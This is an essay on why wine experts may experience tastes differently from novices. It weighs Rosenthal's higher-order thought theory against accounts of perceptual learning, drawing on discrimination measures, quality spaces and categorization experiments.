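# Perceptual Learning and Higher-Order Thought as Explanations of Expert Experience

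## What changes when a novice becomes an expert

Wine tasters, musicians and birdwatchers often report that things taste, sound and look different after years of training. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why. Some hold that training gives people new concepts, which let them become aware of their own sensations in finer detail. This explanation comes from higher-order thought theory, a theory of consciousness that the philosopher David Rosenthal has defended since 1986. Others hold that practice changes perception itself and can do so without any new concepts. More sceptical writers doubt that the experience changes at all and think experts draw better conclusions from much the same sensations.

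Suppose a novice and a trained taster drink the same two red wines, a soft one and a tannic one. The wines are alike except that the tannic wine has more tannin, a group of compounds from grape skins and seeds that make the mouth feel dry and rough. The novice finds that both taste of red wine and, if pressed, guesses which is which. The taster picks out the tannic wine almost every time, describes a grip on her gums that the soft wine lacks, and says the two would have tasted alike to her when she started. According to an article in World of Fine Wine, professionals tend to think that casual drinkers experience wine differently from them because casual drinkers have not yet learned to discriminate and attend to its qualities. Sceptics about wine expertise find this hard to believe. Psychologists have long known of the puzzle. Parr (2018) recalls in *Demystifying wine tasting* that James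 and Eleanor Gibson asked in 1955 what a wine expert has learned that a less experienced taster has not.

### Discriminating, attending, naming and experiencing

Training may have changed which wines the taster can tell apart, what she attends to, what she can name, and what the tasting is like for her. People easily confuse these changes, but one could occur without the others.

Getting better at telling wines apart is the easiest change to test. Spence and Wang (2019), in *Wine expertise*, describe an experiment that Walk ran in 1966. In each of 40 trials, thirty people took two successive sips of white wine and judged whether they were the same or different. Their judgements were 9% better at the end than at the start, with only 20 training trials in between. The gain was statistically significant, but over so few trials some of it may come from familiarity with the task.

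An expert and a novice may attend to different things in the same mouthful. The novice's gums may dry just as the expert's do while he is thinking about fruit. The philosopher Barry Smith describes an example of his own in Wine Anorak's *The Barry Smith interview* (2015). As a novice he bought an expensive Condrieu, a white wine from the Rhône, and was disappointed. A more experienced drinker then mentioned its bitter apricot-kernel flavour and its oiliness, and Smith recognised both in his memory of the wine. It is now one of his favourites. He maintains that it tastes the same as it did, but that he experiences the taste differently because someone directed his attention. By "taste" Smith means a property of the wine, so his claim allows that something in him changed. But he acquired new descriptions, a new focus and a new liking in one conversation, and the example does not show which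 of them changed his experience.

Trained attention also has limits. Spence and Wang report that adding sugar to model wines swayed experts and trained panellists somewhat less than it swayed non-experts. But when 154 wine professionals tasted white wines while listening to music associated with sweetness or sourness, the music shifted their ratings regardless of their years of tasting experience.

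Experts differ most clearly from novices in naming, though the margin can be modest. In a 1984 experiment by Lawless, experts matched an average of 2.6 of six written descriptions to the right wines, compared with 1.8 for non-experts and one expected from guessing. Fluent description is also weak evidence about perception. Parr discusses a study in which Brochet and Dubourdieu analysed the tasting notes of four well-known critics. The notes fell into classes that roughly followed the division between red and white wine but varied greatly from critic to critic. Brochet and Dubourdieu concluded that much of what each critic wrote came from a stored ideal of a red or a white wine, whatever was in the glass.

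The remaining question is whether expertise changes what tasting is like for the taster. Lawless listed changes that one might expect in a wine expert: detecting fainter traces of a compound, discriminating better between clearly noticeable stimuli, recognising a constant feature against a changing background, and applying words more reliably. Even if a taster showed all of these, a sceptic could still maintain that wine tastes the same to the taster as it always did. The purely sensory gains are also smaller than one might suppose. Tempere and colleagues found that wine experts had lower detection thresholds for only two of ten important odour compounds. Spence and Wang conclude that researchers have documented changes in conceptual knowledge much better than changes in smell or taste sensitivity. They suspect that this is partly because tasters train on whole wines but are tested in the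 laboratory on single compounds.

### Gibson's definition of perceptual learning

In a 1963 survey article, Eleanor Gibson gave the classic definition of perceptual learning as any "relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with that array. A stimulus array is whatever pattern of stimulation the senses receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) divides the definition into three conditions: the change must last, it must be a change in perception, and it must result from practice or experience. Read literally, Gibson's definition covers only the stimuli on which a person practised. But her own examples include sexing chicks and reading X-rays, where people apply the skill to new but similar cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perceptual Learning* point out.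 The taster's practice can therefore count when she opens a bottle that is new to her.

Perceptual learning requires a lasting change, so sensory adaptation doesn't count. Someone who stares at a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it sees the rocks drift, but the effect is gone in perhaps half a minute. When a red wine seems harsh only because the previous glass was sweet, that is also adaptation.

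A change in perception counts as perceptual learning only if it results from practice or experience, so the lasting changes that laser eye surgery and brain lesions can cause do not count. Mere exposure can be enough, without deliberate training.

The requirement that the change be perceptual causes most of the trouble, because two other kinds of change can look the same from outside. One is learned inference. Perhaps the tannic wine tastes the same to the trained taster as to the novice, and she has merely learned that a drying sensation of that strength means a lot of tannin. She would then have learned by perceiving, without any change in her perception. In *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Kevin Connolly describes the same choice for Cabernet Sauvignon. Either the wine tastes different to the expert, or it tastes the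 same and she is quicker to infer what it is. Connolly first favoured inference but changed his mind after reading the psychology and neuroscience.

A change in liking can also be mistaken for a change in how something tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a contrarian who goes off his favourite beer when he finds that everyone else now likes it. He no longer likes the beer, but it may well taste the same to him as before. Smith thinks that ordinary drinkers often miss this distinction because they wrongly infer that if one person likes a wine and another does not, it cannot taste the same to both. It might taste exactly the same to them, and they might differ only over whether they like that taste.

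Researchers disagree about what makes a change perceptual. Psychologists such as Robert Goldstone characterise perceptual learning by improved performance, for instance greater sensitivity. Connolly and the philosopher Adrienne Prettyman also require a change in what the perceiving is like. Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, counts lasting changes to the content, format or subjective character of perception, or to its links to action. On Connolly and Prettyman's definition, anyone who calls the taster's improvement "perceptual learning" has already granted that the wine tastes different to her, which is the point in dispute. Jenkin's broader definition leaves that question open.

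### Why better discrimination does not settle the matter

Researchers commonly measure perceptual learning by improvement on perceptual tasks, according to its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A standard measure is sensitivity (d′).

Give the taster one glass at a time, sometimes the soft wine and sometimes the tannic one, and have her answer "tannic" or "soft". Her hit rate is the share of tannic glasses that she calls tannic. Her false-alarm rate is the share of soft glasses that she wrongly calls tannic. Then

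d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% sits at the middle, so z is 0. For 69% it is about 0.5, for 84% about 1, and for 31% and 16% it is about −0.5 and −1. If the taster begins her course with 69% hits and 31% false alarms, her d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1.0. If she ends it with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, it is about 2.0. Somebody who cannot tell the wines apart has equal rates of both and a d′ of zero.

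Subtracting the false alarms separates sensitivity from bias. A drinker who says "tannic" too readily might score 84% hits with 50% false alarms. He would catch as many tannic glasses as the trained taster, but his d′ would be 1 − 0, or about 1.0, no better than hers was on the first day.

The formula assumes that each glass produces an internal signal that varies from sip to sip, so that the soft wine and the tannic wine each produce a bell curve of signals, and the two curves overlap. If the curves have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their centres divided by that spread. It doubles if the centres move twice as far apart or if the spread halves. The signal is whatever finally drives the taster's answer, so her d′ could rise even if her mouth and early sensory processing delivered just what they did before. A later stage, the readout that turns sensory signals into a decision,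 might have learned to rely on dryness and ignore fruit. Memory can also raise d′ when the test involves comparing successive sips. Spence and Wang note that wine experts have better recognition memory for wine odours, and that this helps them on same-or-different tasks.

A real gain in the sensory signal might not change experience. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, points to blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex removes a person's awareness of stimuli that still demonstrably affect what the person does. Someone with blindsight can score above zero for things he reports not seeing. This shows that discrimination and experience can separate, though blindsight results from injury and doesn't show that a wine course ever improves discrimination without changing experience. Experience might also change without a gain in discrimination. If Smith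 is right about his Condrieu, his experience of the wine changed, but nothing in the story suggests that he became any better at telling it from other wines.

### First-order states and higher-order thoughts

To discuss experience separately from performance, philosophers distinguish two kinds of mental state. First-order states, such as the taste of the tannic wine or the sight of its colour, are about the world. A higher-order thought is a thought that one is in a certain mental state, for instance that one is having a dry, gripping taste.

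Higher-order theorists start from the common-sense view that a mental state is not conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. Rosenthal holds that this awareness consists in a higher-order thought, distinct from the taste it is about. Such thoughts are seldom conscious themselves, because a conscious one would need a further thought about it, which threatens a regress. The taster therefore cannot find them by introspecting. Rosenthal treats them as theoretical posits and asks readers to judge them by how well they explain things.

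First-order theorists explain what makes a mental state conscious without appealing to any awareness of that state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes one such approach as explaining conscious experience mainly in terms of states directed at the world. Another is global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when it is widely available for processing in the rest of the mind.

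If Rosenthal is right, the two drinkers could have identical first-order taste states and still differ in what drinking the wine is like for them, because she is aware of her taste in a finer-grained way than he is of his. Rosenthal has used wine tasting to argue for this. A first-order theorist who agrees that drinking the wine is different for them has to explain the difference by the drinkers' first-order states, perhaps including how much attention those states receive.

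### Three jobs for a concept

The dispute over concepts is partly about what concepts are supposed to do. A concept is a general representation that a person can apply to many cases and use in thoughts and inferences. Telling the two wines apart does not require the concept of tannin. The novice might learn to sort the glasses correctly and still be unable, unlike the taster, to think about tannin when there is no wine in front of him or to expect it in a young Barolo.

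The expert might use the concept "tannic" in thoughts about her own sensations. She could then be aware of her taste sensation as tannic, while the novice is aware of his only as somewhat rough. Concepts play this role in higher-order thought theory.

It might instead enter the content of perception, so that the wine itself tastes tannic to her, much as a ball looks round. The Stoics seem to have held a view like this in the third century BCE. Jenkin illustrates it with a trained musician whose concept of an interval allows him to hear a quartal harmony, one built on fourths, where a listener without the concept hears only a pretty melody. Susanna Siegel's modern example is a person hired to cut down all the pine trees in a grove. After some months, pines begin to look different to this person, and Siegel argues that the person's perception has come to represent the property of being a pine.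 Connolly accepts that the trees look different, but he explains the change by a learned pattern of attention to their ordinary visible features, which does not require perceiving the property of being a pine.

Lastly, the concept might reshape perception over time without being part of the result. Chess players learn to see groups of pieces as units, and Jenkin argues that their knowledge of rules and strategy drives this learning, along with the hours they spend looking at boards. Similarly, the taster's teacher tells her to look for the tannin, she searches for it in several hundred glasses, and her palate slowly changes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs cannot alter perception from one moment to the next, but he allowed for this kind of gradual influence.

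These roles are hard to tell apart in a taster who has both the concept and years of practice. In principle, one could separate them by taking the concept away. Suppose she forgot what tannin is but kept everything practice had done to her senses. If the concept had only been a cause, the tannic wine should taste the same to her as before. If it was part of her awareness, or of what she perceives, the experience should lose its detail.

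A trained taster's experience may differ from a novice's because her first-order states have changed, because her awareness of them has changed, or both, since practice might refine the taste and new concepts might refine her awareness of it. Another possibility is that her experience is much the same as the novice's and her judgement alone is different. Only this last explanation conflicts with her own report that two wines once tasted alike to her and now do not.

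## The higher-order account of expert experience

The higher-order explanation of the trained taster has one part about what her taste sensations are and another about what makes them conscious. Many philosophers would not separate the two. According to Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), the most widely accepted view today is that sensations are conscious by their very nature, so nobody can have a taste sensation without experiencing it. On this view, a novice's taste sensations are exactly as fine or as coarse as his experience of them.

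Rosenthal thinks this view makes sensations needlessly mysterious, because if experience is the only source of information about them, nobody can say anything informative about what they are. The philosopher Ned Block, who holds the view, borrows Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that people who have to ask will never know. Rosenthal replies that there are other sources, since people often know from someone's behaviour that they are in pain. He proposes to say what sensations are by what they enable a person to tell apart.

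### Mapping tastes by what a person can tell apart

A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. Suppose glasses of one red wine differ only in tannin, from 1 gram per litre to 3. Comparing them in pairs, the novice can tell 1.0 from 1.5, and 1.5 from 2.0, but nothing closer together. His JND is half a gram per litre, so the full range spans four JNDs. These numbers are invented, and a real JND would probably grow as the wine became more tannic. "Can tell" means "can tell on some agreed share of trials", because people's answers vary.

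Repeating this for sourness, sweetness and every other respect in which he can tell wines apart produces a quality space, an ordering of stimuli in which two wines are far apart if many just noticeable steps lie between them. The space for colours has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness.

One complication is that two glasses the novice cannot tell apart are not necessarily the same. He cannot tell 1.0 from 1.3, or 1.3 from 1.6, yet he can tell 1.0 from 1.6. The usual remedy, which goes back to a 1951 book by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is to compare each glass with all the others. The 1.0 and 1.3 glasses belong at different points because the novice can tell only the first from 1.6.

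So far the space orders only wines. But the novice must be in different states when he drinks 1.0 and 1.5, because if his mouth and brain responded identically to both, he could only guess which was which. Rosenthal calls the properties in which these states differ mental qualities, and he identifies each one by its place in the order. The quality that the 2.0 glass produces is the one two steps above that of the softest glass and two below that of the harshest, with its place on every other dimension specified in the same way. People already describe tastes in much this way, as rougher than one thing and less sour than another.

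Consciousness plays no part in this construction. The experimenter varies the wines and records whether the novice tells them apart, without asking what they are like for him. Rosenthal therefore does not base his theory on multidimensional scaling, which builds a similar map from people's ratings of how alike things seem. He accepts it as a practical shortcut, but the ratings depend on how things appear to the raters, which he wants to explain separately.

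Rosenthal also argues that mental qualities do occur without consciousness. In a 1983 study by Anthony Marcel, people guessed the colours of stimuli they reported not seeing, and were right more than 80% of the time. Liam Norman and colleagues (2014) used a second image, called a mask, to keep people from consciously seeing a coloured stimulus. The hidden stimulus still influenced how people processed the mask when the two had the same surface colour, but not when they matched only in the light they reflected. He infers that the hidden stimulus produced a state with a colour quality.

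A critic can answer that neural processing guides these responses without any quality being involved. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then guide conscious discrimination too, which would leave conscious colours and tastes with no role. This reply is weaker than he thinks, because processing that can guide discrimination by itself in one case may not be what guides it in another. But a first-order theorist could accept the whole map, including unconscious places on it, and still reject Rosenthal's account of what makes a quality conscious.

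### How a thought makes a taste conscious

On Rosenthal's theory, a thought about a taste makes it conscious only if the thought meets certain conditions, which Lane and Liang (2008) list in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*. The thought must actually occur, so a disposition to have it isn't enough. It must assert that the person is in the state, so hoping or wondering doesn't count. And it must not seem to the person to rest on anything else, such as an inference. If a taster believes she is tasting something bitter only because a friend inferred it from her face and told her, her belief does not make a bitter taste conscious.

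The higher-order thought represents the taste by its place in the quality space, and it may do so more or less exactly. When the novice drinks the glass with 2.5 grams, his taste state is three steps up his scale, one short of the top. But the thought that makes it conscious may represent it only as somewhere in the upper half, as a fairly rough red. His experience is then of a fairly rough taste and nothing more definite. If the taster has the same taste state and her thought represents it as just short of the harshest, her experience is more definite. Neither of them needs to put any of this into words.

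Rosenthal illustrates the difference with colours. Two very similar hues can look the same when people see them one after the other but plainly different side by side. He attributes this to awareness, since people can place each hue more exactly when both are in view. Fading memory of the first hue might explain it just as well. Either way, people can become aware of a finer difference within seconds, without learning any concept.

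An experiment by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues (2020) gives a clearer case of coarse awareness. They showed people images for tiny fractions of a second. At some durations, people could tell that an image had appeared but thought they couldn't tell what it was. When they had to choose between answers, they identified the images well above chance. Rosenthal concludes that a perception can be conscious in some respects and still contain details the person is unaware of. He would say the same of a novice who tastes "red wine" and still guesses correctly which glass has more tannin.

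### The argument from wine and the oboe

Rosenthal argued in his 2002 essay "Explaining Consciousness" that concepts determine how finely a person is aware of her sensations. As Lane and Liang recount the argument, he points to a "striking connection" between the higher-order thoughts people can have and the sensory qualities they can be aware of. People who learn new concepts for tastes and smells, as trainee wine tasters do, usually become conscious of finer differences among their sensations.

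Rosenthal holds that how we are aware of our sensations depends on our concepts, even the most general ones. A listener who has the concept of an oboe can be aware of her auditory sensation as the sound of an oboe. Without that concept, she could still be aware of it as the sound of a woodwind. Without the concept of a woodwind, she would be aware of a more generic sound, and without even the concept of a sound, she would be aware only of having some sensation. If she also lost the concept of a sensation, she could have no thought about the sensation at all. Rosenthal concludes that nothing conscious would then remain, although the auditory state would continue unconsciously.

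Rosenthal argues by inference to the best explanation. People's awareness of their sensations varies with the concepts they have, and thoughts are made of concepts, so he proposes that awareness of a sensation consists in a thought about it.

Tasters do report the change he starts from. But a wine course gives them new concepts along with several hundred glasses of wine, a teacher who points things out and a reason to pay attention. Even Smith's single conversation about the Condrieu changed several things at once. So the reports support a connection between training and experience, but they do not isolate the effect of the concepts.

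The sequence from oboe to bare sensation is a thought experiment, and its early steps are open to doubt. Someone who has never heard of oboes or woodwinds still hears an oboe as thin and reedy, with a definite pitch, rather than as a generic noise, and could tell it from a flute if the two played in turn. Rosenthal can answer that this listener still has concepts such as "thin" and "high", which the experiment is also meant to remove. But it is hard to know what the listener's experience would be like without them. A first-order theorist will say that the listener would hear the same sound in the same detail and merely be unable to recognise or classify it. Anyone who finds that plausible has no reason to accept that losing concepts makes the experience itself coarser.

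The final step, from hardly any awareness to no experience, depends on the principle that a state is not conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. Rosenthal would say that the oboe sensation remains, with all its qualities, after the listener's awareness of it has gone, just as a painting remains after someone stops describing it. Someone who accepts the principle might still think that this awareness is more like perceiving than thinking, in which case it need not disappear along with the concepts.

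It is also unclear whether higher-order thoughts are the best explanation. The new concept might have changed the taste, or the teacher's words might have changed what the taster attends to. Lane and Liang call the wine example suggestive but say that an empirical theory needs confirmed predictions or failed attempts to refute it. They also object that Rosenthal often says only that higher-order thoughts "accompany" conscious states, without specifying what kind of non-accidental connection he means. They point out that women's skirt lengths have gone up and down with the stock market, a correlation that explains nothing.

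This criticism seems fair for the claim about concepts. The experiments with masked colours give Rosenthal independent evidence that people can be unaware of some of what they perceive, but not that concepts make them aware of it. For that claim, the theory relies heavily on the examples of the wine taster and the oboe.

### When the taste itself changes

Rosenthal can accept that practice sharpens perception. Suppose that after a year of tasting, the novice can tell 1.0 from 1.25, and so on up the scale. His JND has halved, so there are now eight steps between the softest glass and the harshest instead of four. Mental qualities are the properties that enable him to tell the glasses apart, so finer discrimination means he has more of them.

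These extra qualities may stay unconscious. If the taster's higher-order thoughts still place each taste only in the upper or lower half of the scale, he will sort the glasses better, but they will taste the same to him as before. Rosenthal thinks there are examples of such unconscious detail in vision, including a study by Diana Raffman in which people matched colours more finely than they judged them. The taster's higher-order thoughts might also become more exact while his JND stayed at half a gram, in which case wine would taste different to him but he would sort it no better. Rosenthal doubts that being conscious adds much to a state's usefulness, so he should not expect a new concept to improve anyone's discrimination merely by refining awareness.

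It can be hard to say whether training has added a quality or only given someone the chance to use it. Rosenthal meets a similar difficulty in the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has seen only black, white and grey and then sees something red. Red is many steps from every shade she knows, so the discriminations she has already made don't fix its place on her map. Rosenthal places it by potential JNDs. Many paler reds lie between grey and this red, and her visual system would let her tell some of them apart if she saw them. Likewise, if the novice wine drinker could always have told 2.0 from 2.25 but nobody had ever poured them for him, the quality was already on his map. If he could tell them apart only after the year's practice, the practice added it.

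Concepts may alter first-order states too. Berger and Rosenthal argue in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* that people perceive simple properties such as colours, sounds and tastes through mental qualities alone. Perceiving something as belonging to a kind, as when someone sees a dog as a dog, also requires a concept of the sort used in thinking. The mental qualities dispose the person to apply the concept through what Berger and Rosenthal call a quasi-inferential link. Like an inference, the link leads fairly reliably from one representation to another, but it is not an inference because a mental quality contains no concepts from which to infer anything.

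On this account, when a taster perceives a wine as a Barolo, its grip, sourness and smell together dispose her to conceptualise it that way. A novice might have all the same mental qualities and perceive only a red wine. Berger and Rosenthal count the taster's conceptualising as part of perception because her current mental qualities tightly determine it, whereas a belief that the wine is a Barolo could come from reading the label. Such conceptualising can also persist despite contrary beliefs. A pile of laundry may still look like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room, and a wine might still taste like a Barolo to someone who has just read "Shiraz" on the bottle.

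Rosenthal can agree with first-order theorists that training adds mental qualities and that new concepts change what people perceive things as. But unlike them, he thinks neither change affects what tasting is like unless the taster's awareness of her own state also changes.

### Learning the word "tannin"

In *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Richard Brown asks why acquiring a concept would alter experience, if it does. The concept might have become available for use in higher-order thoughts, or having it might somehow have changed the first-order states. He suggests testing whether a person's taste states stay the same when she learns the word "tannin". If they do, he thinks that supports the higher-order theory. He considers this an open empirical question.

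To support the higher-order account, an experiment would have to show that the person's experience changed while her taste states did not. If neither changed, she would only have learned a word. Showing that taste states have not changed is difficult, because a crude measure can miss a small change. An experimenter could compare her just-noticeable difference for tannin before and after learning, and look for changes in how her brain responds to it.

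Berger and Rosenthal's account of kinds raises a further problem because it makes "taste state" ambiguous. Learning the word might lead the woman to perceive the wine as tannic for the first time without changing her mental qualities. Brown's test is fair to both sides only if it separates these two aspects of her first-order state. Otherwise, a first-order theorist could explain her new experience by the concept's role in perception, even though her sensations were the same.

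Berger and Rosenthal do not require language for concepts, so learning a word is not the same as acquiring a concept. They take no position on what having a concept requires, but mention a view on which the ability to infer one thought from another is enough. Rosenthal supposes that infants first become aware of their sensations when they puzzle over whether, say, a sight and a touch come from the same object. A drinker might therefore have had a concept of that drying grip for years before learning its name, and learning it might then change nothing.

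The test can also count more strongly against first-order theories than against Rosenthal's. If the taster's experience changed but the taste states did not, first-order theorists would find the result hard to explain. If the taste states did change, Rosenthal would not be refuted, since he allows for that, but he would have less reason to think that a change in awareness was needed to explain the taster's report.

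### What "tannic" adds to "rougher than"

A familiar objection to giving concepts a role in perception is that people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Berger and Rosenthal answer that people can pick out any shade with comparative concepts, such as brightness, closeness to neighbouring colours and closeness to the colours of familiar objects. Someone with no concept for a particular red can still think of it as slightly darker than a ripe tomato and a little nearer to orange than a certain brick.

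This is a problem for the argument from wine, because the novice has comparative concepts too. He can think of one mouthful as rougher than another, or as drying his gums the way strong tea does. If such concepts can pick out any taste, however subtle, his higher-order thoughts could always have been as precise as the taster's, and it is unclear what he lacked before he learned the concept "tannic".

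One answer is that a novice can have a concept without using it. A higher-order thought must actually occur, and perhaps the novice could have compared the roughness of his wine with that of tea but never did. That is plausible, but then possessing the concept does not explain the difference between the novice and the expert. Something else must explain why only the expert has the thought, and the obvious candidate is attention, which first-order theorists also appeal to.

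Having other wines to compare with might matter more. A novice with one glass in front of him has few other wines in mind, while the taster remembers hundreds and can place this one among them. This answer fits well with the fact that people can tell some hues apart only side by side. It also predicts that, if the two drinkers have equal JNDs, the novice will be as sharply aware of a difference in tannin as the taster when both glasses stand before him, but will fall behind her when he has to judge a single glass on its own. But on this answer, her memory for wines explains much of what Rosenthal attributed to concepts.

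I think Rosenthal's best reply would start from the examples that he and Berger choose. To pick out a shade of red by comparison, a person needs a concept of some way in which colours vary, such as brightness or closeness to orange. The novice may lack a concept of this kind for wine. He might use "rougher" for the drying effect of tannin, the sharpness of acid and the burn of alcohol alike, so that all his comparisons place the taste on a single muddled scale. The concept "tannic" would give him a separate dimension. On this reply, new concepts still make experience finer, but only where a dimension is missing, and it is unclear how anyone acquires a concept for a quality that he has never noticed. Where the novice already has the right dimension, his experience might become finer without any new concept, and Rosenthal's prediction is then much closer to his rivals'.

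### Thoughts that are finer than the taste

If higher-order thoughts determine what an experience is like, a taster's thoughts could be more detailed than her taste sensations. Rosenthal accepts that this happens. Lane and Liang mention his example of parafoveal vision, vision just outside the centre of gaze. Sensations there have low resolution but seem clear and focused because, he says, higher-order thoughts represent them as sharper than they are. Likewise, a taster whose just noticeable difference is half a gram might have thoughts that distinguish wines to the nearest quarter gram. She would then experience differences that her palate had not detected.

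People sometimes claim to find differences where there are none. In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer those on the right. They explained their choices by colour and texture, and tended to stand by their explanations even when the experimenters told them the stockings were identical. Lane and Liang hesitate to conclude that these people experienced the differences, since they may only have believed in them. The same doubt arises over the critics whose tasting notes seemed to come from a stored ideal of a red or white wine, and who may not have experienced the flavours they described.

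Lane and Liang's main objection concerns a more extreme possibility, in which someone has a higher-order thought about a sensation that does not exist. They find two versions of the theory in Rosenthal's writings. In the first, a conscious experience requires both a sensation and a thought about it, while in the second the thought alone is enough. The wine and oboe examples seem to presuppose the first version, because in both a concept makes someone aware of a sensation she already has. But Rosenthal also says there can be something it is like to be in a state with certain qualities even if no such state occurs.

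Lane and Liang also use medical cases. People with Anton's syndrome are blind through brain damage and deny it, and some have vivid visual hallucinations although the brain areas needed for sight are damaged. Some people who have been deaf from birth and develop schizophrenia report hearing voices, although the meaning of these reports is disputed. Lane and Liang point out that concepts play a different part here than in wine tasting. A trainee taster learns a concept and then notices more, while the voices a deaf person reports are involuntary and conflict with his belief that he cannot hear. Lane and Liang conclude that wine tasting gives a misleading picture of how much higher-order thoughts explain. However, damage to an eye or part of the brain may not eliminate every internal sensory state, and they concede that clinical cases vary greatly.

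Rosenthal does not regard a missing sensation as fundamentally different from a misrepresented one, and he thinks a large enough mismatch can be described either way. He also answers a related objection from the philosophers Karen Neander and Joseph Levine, who imagine a person with a red sensation and a higher-order thought that it is green. Levine argues that if the person experiences green, the sensation does nothing. Rosenthal replies that the sensation still determines how the person reacts, even though the thought determines what he experiences. The person would sincerely report seeing green while being primed for red.

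John Grimes (1996) changed pictures during viewers' eye movements, when almost no information from the eye reaches the visual cortex, and 18% of viewers missed a prominent object's change from green to red. Rosenthal thinks these viewers went on experiencing green while their visual systems registered red. They might instead have experienced red without noticing that the color had changed, but Rosenthal finds this implausible. He cites a replication he took part in as evidence that viewers who miss a change often remain aware of the earlier picture.

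Training need not make a taster misrepresent her wine. If she had the finer taste sensations all along and her thoughts now capture them, her awareness has become more accurate. Rosenthal counts incomplete awareness as a minor kind of misrepresentation, so by his standard the novice, who misses most of what he tastes, is the one who gets his own state wrong. Blind tasting can help to settle whether a particular taster's thoughts match her taste sensations or add differences that the sensations lack. If she can tell apart the glasses that she says taste different, her palate has detected a difference between them. If she does no better than chance, her thoughts probably add differences, though on Rosenthal's theory the wines may still taste different to her.

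This last possibility weakens the argument from wine. If a thought can supply detail that the sensation lacks, a taster's report that wine has become more detailed for her does not show that her sensations had that detail before she acquired the concept. Showing that would require testing novices at the start of the course and finding that, when made to guess, they could already tell the wines apart about as finely as trained tasters do, while insisting that the wines all tasted the same.

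## How practice changes perception

Rosenthal accepts that practice can change a taster's sensations, but his theory does not explain how. Psychologists have proposed several ways, none of which requires the taster to have a thought about her sensations. Goldstone's *Perceptual Learning* (1998) groups them into four mechanisms. A taster may come to give tannin more weight than other features when she compares wines (attentional weighting). She may begin to perceive a difference that she could not perceive before (differentiation), or perceive as one thing what she used to perceive as several (unitization). Repeated exposure may also give her detectors specialised for certain wines, or for a feature that many wines share (imprinting). Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu think that much of the improvement needs none of these mechanisms, because the brain can learn to make better use of the same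 sensory signals.

The mechanisms differ in how much help the learner needs. A category label identifies the kind of thing in front of her, such as a Barolo. Feedback shows whether her answer was right, and animals can receive it as food. Most experiments on categories combine the two, because the experimenter corrects a wrong answer by giving the right label. People can also learn with neither, through repeated exposure to the same things. Learning a new concept may contribute to a mechanism that needs labels, but it probably doesn't drive one that works by exposure alone.

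### Attentional weighting

Suppose a drinker registers how tannic and how acidic a wine is, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Write each wine as a pair of numbers with tannin first, so that (6, 5) and (4, 5) differ only in tannin. How far apart they are for her depends on how much each dimension counts:

d = Σ w|x − y|

For each dimension, she takes the gap between the two wines' values, x and y, and multiplies it by that dimension's weight, w. The distance d is the total. A further step converts distance into similarity:

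similarity = exp(−d)

Similarity is 1 when the distance is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. A novice who puts a weight of 0.2 on tannin and 0.8 on acidity gets d = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4, and a similarity of 0.67. If training reverses the weights, d rises to 1.6 and the similarity falls to 0.20. For her, the wines still have tannin values of 6 and 4 and an acidity value of 5. Robert Nosofsky, who developed models of this kind, describes the change as stretching the dimension that matters.

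If the weights must add up to 1, stretching one dimension shrinks the other. The same training therefore raises the similarity of two wines that differ only in acidity, (5, 6) and (5, 4), from 0.20 to 0.67. An experimenter testing for attentional weighting would look for better discrimination all along the trained dimension, including between wines the taster never practised with, and perhaps for worse discrimination on the dimension she learned to disregard.

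She could produce the same pattern by deciding to think about tannin for an evening, which would not be a lasting change in perception. But people cannot always control trained attention. In a 1977 study by Shiffrin and Schneider, people practised searching for certain letters. When those letters later became distractors, they still drew attention even when people tried to ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that expert football players look at an opponent's hips for longer than non-experts do when defending.

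The formula applies only if the drinker can attend to tannin and acidity separately. Op de Beeck and Wagemans point out that people can easily attend to a shape's size and ignore its brightness, so size and brightness are "separable" dimensions. A colour's saturation and brightness are "integral", which means that people find it hard or impossible to ignore one while judging the other. Tannin and acidity may be integral for a novice, in which case he has no separate weights to adjust.

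Weighting usually requires some sign of which dimension matters. A category label can provide one, and so can a reward. Pigeons, for example, can learn through reward to attend to whether a photograph contains a human being. Earlier exposure can also hinder learning. Animals find it harder to associate a stimulus with reward if it previously varied independently of reward than if they had never encountered it.

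### Sorting squares by size or brightness

In *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, Goldstone (1994) used four experiments to test whether learning to sort things changes how well people can tell them apart. Hendrickson (2015) describes the central comparison in *Understanding the Impact of Differentiation and Unitization on the Perceptual Features Learned*. It used 16 squares that varied in size and brightness. One group learned to sort them by size, with the smaller eight in one category and the larger eight in the other. Another group learned to sort the same squares by brightness. Everyone then judged whether pairs of squares were physically identical, and Goldstone calculated d′ from the answers.

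People became more sensitive to differences on the dimension they had sorted by, especially at the border between the categories. The size group improved most at telling the second size from the third, and the brightness group improved most at telling the second level of brightness from the third. Both groups had seen the same squares, so exposure alone cannot explain why they improved on different pairs.

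The losses were less regular. There was only one case, involving separable dimensions, in which people became worse at telling apart squares they had learned to group together. They never became worse at telling apart squares in the same category that differed on the dimension they had sorted by. Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998) found that category learning could make members of a category seem more alike, so researchers disagree about what the training does. *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust across Different Assessment Tasks* (De Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues, 2016) notes that the effects can depend on the test, how experimenters construct the stimuli, and whether people have verbal labels available during the test.

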